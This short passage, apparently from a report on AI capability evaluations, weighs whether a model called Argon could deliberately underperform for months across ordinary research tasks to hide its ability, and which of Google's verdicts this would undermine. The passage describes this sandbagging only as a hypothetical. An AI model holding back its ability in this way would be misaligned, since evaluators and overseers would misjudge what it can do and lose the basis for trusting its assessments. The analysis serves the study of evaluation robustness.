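Evidence from everyday research makes it harder for a model to hide its ability. The model would have to work badly for months, across thousands of ordinary jobs, without any engineer noticing that it sometimes did much better, which is far harder than failing five tasks. If a model did manage it, Google's verdict on the acceleration level would still be correct, because a model that holds back in its daily work has not sped up research. The verdict on the automation level could be wrong, because that level depends on what a model can do, and Google would have judged Argon on deliberately weakened performance.
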